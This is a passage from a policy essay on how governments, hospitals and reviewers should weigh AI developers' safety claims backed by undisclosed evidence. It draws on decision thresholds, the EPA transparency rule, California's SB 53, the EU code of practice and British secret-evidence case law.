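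Philosophers still disagree about how far Rudner's conclusion extends. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends its conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, reply to a critic who wants to keep such values out of risk assessment. They argue that inquiry involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. For safety claims, whether the people who bear the risk can see which value judgments scientists made may matter more than whether scientists can avoid making them.

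### The decision threshold

Jeffrey describes someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake, who has to weigh an afternoon's skating against a soaking. The hospital manager can use the same method. Suppose that using the system brings a benefit *B* if it is safe and a loss *L* if it isn't, while not using it brings neither. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, the expected value of using it is *pB* − (1 − *p*)*L*. This is above zero only if

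*p* > *L* / (*L* + *B*)

If *B* is set to 1, *L* is the ratio of the loss to the benefit. The manager needs a probability above 0.8 if *L* is 4, above 0.9 if *L* is 9 and above 0.99 if *L* is 99. In the earlier example, the developer's word raised her probability to 0.864, and a reviewer's agreement raised it further by an amount that depended on what the reviewer had seen.

| What the manager has to go on | Probability of safety | *L* = 4 | *L* = 9 | *L* = 99 |
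|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's word | 0.864 | Use | Don't use | Don't use |
| The developer's word, and a reviewer who saw selected evidence | 0.884 | Use | Don't use | Don't use |
| The developer's word, and a reviewer who saw all the evidence | 0.95 | Use | Use | Don't use |

The developer's word alone justifies using the system if the loss would be less than about 6.3 times the benefit. If the fully informed reviewer agrees, the limit rises to 19 times.

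If the evidence isn't good enough, the manager can reduce the possible loss instead of looking for more evidence. For example, she could let the system draft letters but not change patients' records, or run it for a month alongside the old system. With a smaller *L*, the evidence she already has might be enough.

She can also work out whether a review is worth waiting for. If she loses nothing by waiting and uses the system only if the fully informed reviewer agrees, her expected gain at *L* = 4 rises from 0.32 to 0.61. At *L* = 9, where she would otherwise reject the system, it rises from 0 to 0.41. At *L* = 99, the review adds nothing, because she would reject the system even after a favourable verdict. A review of selected evidence adds only 0.05 at *L* = 4 and nothing at the two higher levels.

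The calculation does not specify whose benefits and losses count. A developer deciding whether to release a model gets much of the benefit, while strangers may bear most of the loss. A developer that counts only its own losses will set its threshold too low. Jeffrey's advice to let users decide has the same weakness, because a user may also ignore harm to others. This is a reason for governments to set rules for claims about disasters, even if they let hospitals choose their own scheduling software.

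### Rejecting claims without public evidence

The simplest rule for a government is to disregard any claim whose evidence the public can't inspect. In 2018 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed something close to this for research on pollutants. It wanted to ensure that the public could get the dose-response data behind the most important studies it relied on. Such data show how the effect of a substance changes with the amount people are exposed to. A 2020 revision offered two options, which were to use only studies whose data outsiders could reanalyse or to give such studies more weight.

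The final version, the EPA's *Strengthening Transparency in Pivotal Science Underlying Significant Regulatory Actions* (2021), took the milder option. The EPA would give a study "lesser consideration", and explain why, if outsiders couldn't reanalyse its data. Confidential data counted as available if qualified people could reanalyse them under restricted access. The EPA Administrator could also exempt a study, for instance if its data predated the rule or a third party had already reanalysed them.

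The EPA argued that open data let outside experts find errors, try other assumptions and hold the agency to account. It quoted the line "Transparency is superior to trust" from a manifesto by scientists. Eilperin and Dennis (2021), in *EPA Finalizes Rule to Limit Science Behind Public Health Safeguards*, report that the Administrator, Andrew Wheeler, made a similar case in the *Wall Street Journal*. They described the rule as requiring researchers to disclose their raw data before the agency could rely on their conclusions. That description fits the earlier proposals better than the final text.

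Opponents told the EPA that the rule would favour industry and suppress research on human health. The research most at risk follows thousands of people for years and links their medical records to the air they breathe, usually under a promise of confidentiality. The Administrator could have chosen to exempt the Six Cities Study because of its age and its independent reanalysis, but a new study might have had neither advantage. The rule also did little to make such research easier to check. An EPA fact sheet (2021) says the rule didn't require the agency to collect or publish the data, or anyone to set up a way of sharing them.

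The rule lasted less than four weeks. The EPA issued it on 6 January 2021, and environmental groups sued five days later. On 27 January a federal court in Montana ruled that the EPA had used the wrong legal power. The agency had relied on its authority over internal procedures, but the court found that a rule about how much weight to give evidence affects the outcome of decisions. According to the EPA's notice removing the rule (2021), the agency then asked the court to annul it. The court did so on 1 February, without deciding whether the policy was good science.

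Rejecting secret evidence has different effects depending on what the evidence is supposed to show. If a regulator ignores secret evidence that a product is safe, the product stays off the market until someone produces better evidence, but if it ignores secret evidence that a pollutant is deadly, people keep breathing the pollutant. Rejection is therefore cautious only when the law requires the maker to prove its product safe. The EPA rule covered both kinds of evidence, but giving less weight to health studies of pollutants already in the air would tend to favour weaker limits.

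People can also benefit from casting doubt on published evidence. Salon's *A huge setback* (2026) reports that the EPA's deputy administrator sent a memo telling the agency's offices to review their use of more than 500 chemical toxicity assessments. The assessments had a reputation for detail and for repeated review by many scientists. Robert Sussman, a lawyer who has worked for chemical companies, environmental groups and the EPA, said that polluters could now use the memo to challenge limits they disliked. The EPA replied that the memo did not allow anyone to ignore existing regulations.

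President Trump returned to open evidence in May 2025 with an executive order, the White House's *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (2025). AERA's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”*, by an association of education researchers, reports that the order requires agencies to publish data, models and analyses. The Justice Department's *New Executive Order on “Gold Standard Science”* likewise explains that certain scientific information must be published without waiting for a request. The order mainly governs what agencies must release, whereas the EPA's rule set out which studies should count for less.

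The order also requires gold standard science to be "structured for falsifiability of hypotheses". A study based on confidential medical records can meet this requirement, since secrecy doesn't make a claim unfalsifiable. The order lists transparency separately, so the falsifiability requirement isn't a reason to reject confidential research.

Barnett and Thiergart think that AI developers should still run tests whose assumptions they can't justify, because the tests can reveal a danger, but that nobody should use a good result to argue that a system is safe.

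The main drawback of rejection is that it throws away useful information. At *L* = 4, a manager who ignores everything unpublished stays at her initial probability of 0.8, which is exactly the threshold, so she expects to gain nothing from using the system. If she took account of the developer's word and the fully informed review, she could expect to gain 0.61. Rejection can still be defended, because the experiments by Jin and colleagues suggest that people aren't good at discounting claims, and a strict rule gives developers a reason to publish.

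The argument about incentives is convincing when a developer withholds evidence because publishing it would be inconvenient, but much weaker for medical records or instructions for making a weapon, which should stay secret whatever the incentives. A rule that lets confidential review count, as the EPA's final version did, preserves most of the incentive without punishing people who have a good reason for secrecy. For the most serious risks, rejecting a developer's unsupported word does little harm, because at *L* = 99 it could not have justified using the system anyway.

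### Accepting claims and punishing false ones

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, relies more on the developer's own statements. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

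Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though the law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

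This policy is fast because a developer doesn't have to wait for a regulator's approval, and it gives the public a specific statement to compare with later events. The duty to keep the full text also lets investigators find out what a redacted passage said, even years later.

But the penalty is small for companies of this size. A company that earned $10 million from a false claim and paid a single $1 million penalty would still be $9 million better off. Investors and customers may also be able to sue under other laws, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes exposure more likely. These risks probably matter more to a large company than the penalty.

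Larger penalties would help only up to a point. In the hospital example, even if the developer were completely honest, the manager's probability would rise only to about 0.95, which is enough at *L* = 9 but not at *L* = 99. Larger penalties would also do little about vague ratings such as "very low", which are hard to prove false. Punishment comes after the false statement, and often after the harm. The prospect of a fine may keep a company honest about ordinary risks, but no fine could compensate people for a catastrophe. SB 53 partly reflects this by requiring developers to summarise for the state their assessments of risks from models they use internally, which the public may never see.

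### Matching the decision to the evidence

Under a third policy, a claim counts for more as more independent people examine the evidence, and more examination is required as the possible harm increases. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies part of this idea. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Most leading American developers signed its chapter on safety, though Meta refused to sign the code.

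Under that chapter, a developer of one of the most advanced models gives the EU's AI Office its safety framework and a detailed report on the model, including why it considers the risks acceptable. The developer usually has to involve independent evaluators as well. It publishes only a summary, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing the risks. The summary may leave out commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken the developer's safeguards. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the underlying duties up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

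Illinois has chosen outside audits of AI developers. How useful such an audit is to a hospital manager depends on what the auditor has to check. An auditor might confirm that a developer followed its own safety plan without judging whether the plan was any good. Compliance is easier to check, but the manager also needs to know whether the plan was good.

Brundage and colleagues would give the most information to the people with the most responsibility, so the public would see a summary or a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would see everything. They also want governments to require audits of AI systems bought for public use, and to set stronger requirements in fields such as health and defence. A public hospital could then demand a more thorough audit for a system that sets drug doses than for one that schedules appointments. Brundage and colleagues' levels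 of assurance, which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust, would make such a requirement easier to write.

A drawback of graded acceptance is that people have to trust the regulator's judgment of evidence they can't see. A regulator may lack staff or become too friendly with the companies it supervises. Even a careful regulator may have little influence, as the FDA did over the stockpiling of Tamiflu. A regulator can reduce these problems by publishing its conclusion, its main doubts and the kinds of evidence it saw. If the FDA's doubts had reached the officials deciding on the stockpiles, they might at least have asked Roche for the trial reports sooner.

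Graded acceptance also requires someone to decide how large the possible loss is, and companies will argue for a low figure. The other two policies involve the same judgment, since a government that rejects all unpublished evidence treats the loss from wrongly accepting a claim as very large, and one that accepts every claim unless someone proves it false treats that loss as small. Graded acceptance at least lets people see the judgment and argue about it.

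Discounting such claims seems to be the best general policy, with elements of accepting and rejecting them. Penalties for false claims make the developer's word more informative, so a hospital can reasonably rely on it when a mistake would do little harm and be reversible. For moderate risks, the hospital should wait for a well-informed outside review. For catastrophic risks, the developer's word shouldn't be enough even if it is the only evidence available, and a single favourable review may not be enough.

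### Secret evidence in court

British courts have had to decide how much someone must be told about evidence they can't see. In some national security cases, a judge considers evidence that is kept secret from the person it concerns. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, sees the evidence and argues on that person's behalf. After reading it, the advocate generally needs the court's permission to discuss the case with that person.

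The British government used secret evidence to impose control orders on terrorism suspects, restricting where the men could go and whom they could meet. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a special advocate wasn't enough to make the use of secret evidence fair. Each man had to know what lawyers call the gist, which is enough about the allegations to give his advocate effective instructions, even if he couldn't see the evidence itself.

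The reason for the rule is that even a skilled reviewer may lack facts that only the affected person has. Suppose the secret evidence puts a man at a meeting in Leeds on a day when he can prove he was in hospital in Cardiff. The special advocate, not knowing this, might find the evidence convincing. A judge can rarely be sure that someone who was never told of an allegation would have had no answer to it. One of the judges, Lord Hoffmann, agreed with the result only because a European court had already decided the point. He thought the European decision was wrong and might destroy the system of control orders.

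Outsiders can also know facts relevant to a safety claim that the developer doesn't. A hospital knows how its staff actually use an AI system, and a biologist may know an easier route to a weapon than the one a developer tested. They can't help if the developer publishes only "we tested the model and the risk is low". A gist might read (this example is invented): "We tested whether the model could help an untrained person with five stages of growing a dangerous virus. It helped with two. We consider the risk acceptable because the other three are harder." A virologist could challenge the last sentence without seeing the test questions. Barnett and Thiergart's proposed list of assumptions would serve as a gist of the whole argument.

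Current reviews of AI developers lack an equivalent of the special advocate, who argues for the person who can't see the evidence. A reviewer such as METR usually tries to reach a balanced verdict instead. Governments could appoint someone with full access to the evidence to argue against a safety claim. In British cases, a judge decides whether the gist is adequate. For a safety claim, an outside reviewer would have to do this, because a developer that writes its own gist could leave out the most worrying part.

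The analogy is limited because the government uses secret evidence against the person whose freedom a control order restricts, whereas a developer uses it in favour of its own product. The people whom the product might harm aren't accused of anything. The British courts also don't require a gist in every case. In 2011 the Supreme Court held in *Home Office v Tariq* that an immigration officer who claimed discrimination after losing his security clearance didn't have to be given one. How much a person must be told therefore depends partly on what is at stake, much as Rudner thought the amount of evidence required should.

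The hardest cases are those where even a gist would reveal too much. METR said this of some of Anthropic's redactions in November. After the *AF* judgment, the government faced the same difficulty and revoked the orders against AF and another man rather than tell them more. The equivalent for a developer would be to stop using the evidence to support its public claim. Requiring this would be too strict for a scheduling system, because a reviewer's verdict could be informative enough without a gist. But it may be reasonable to insist on a gist for a system that might cause a catastrophe, even though this would sometimes keep a safe system off the market.
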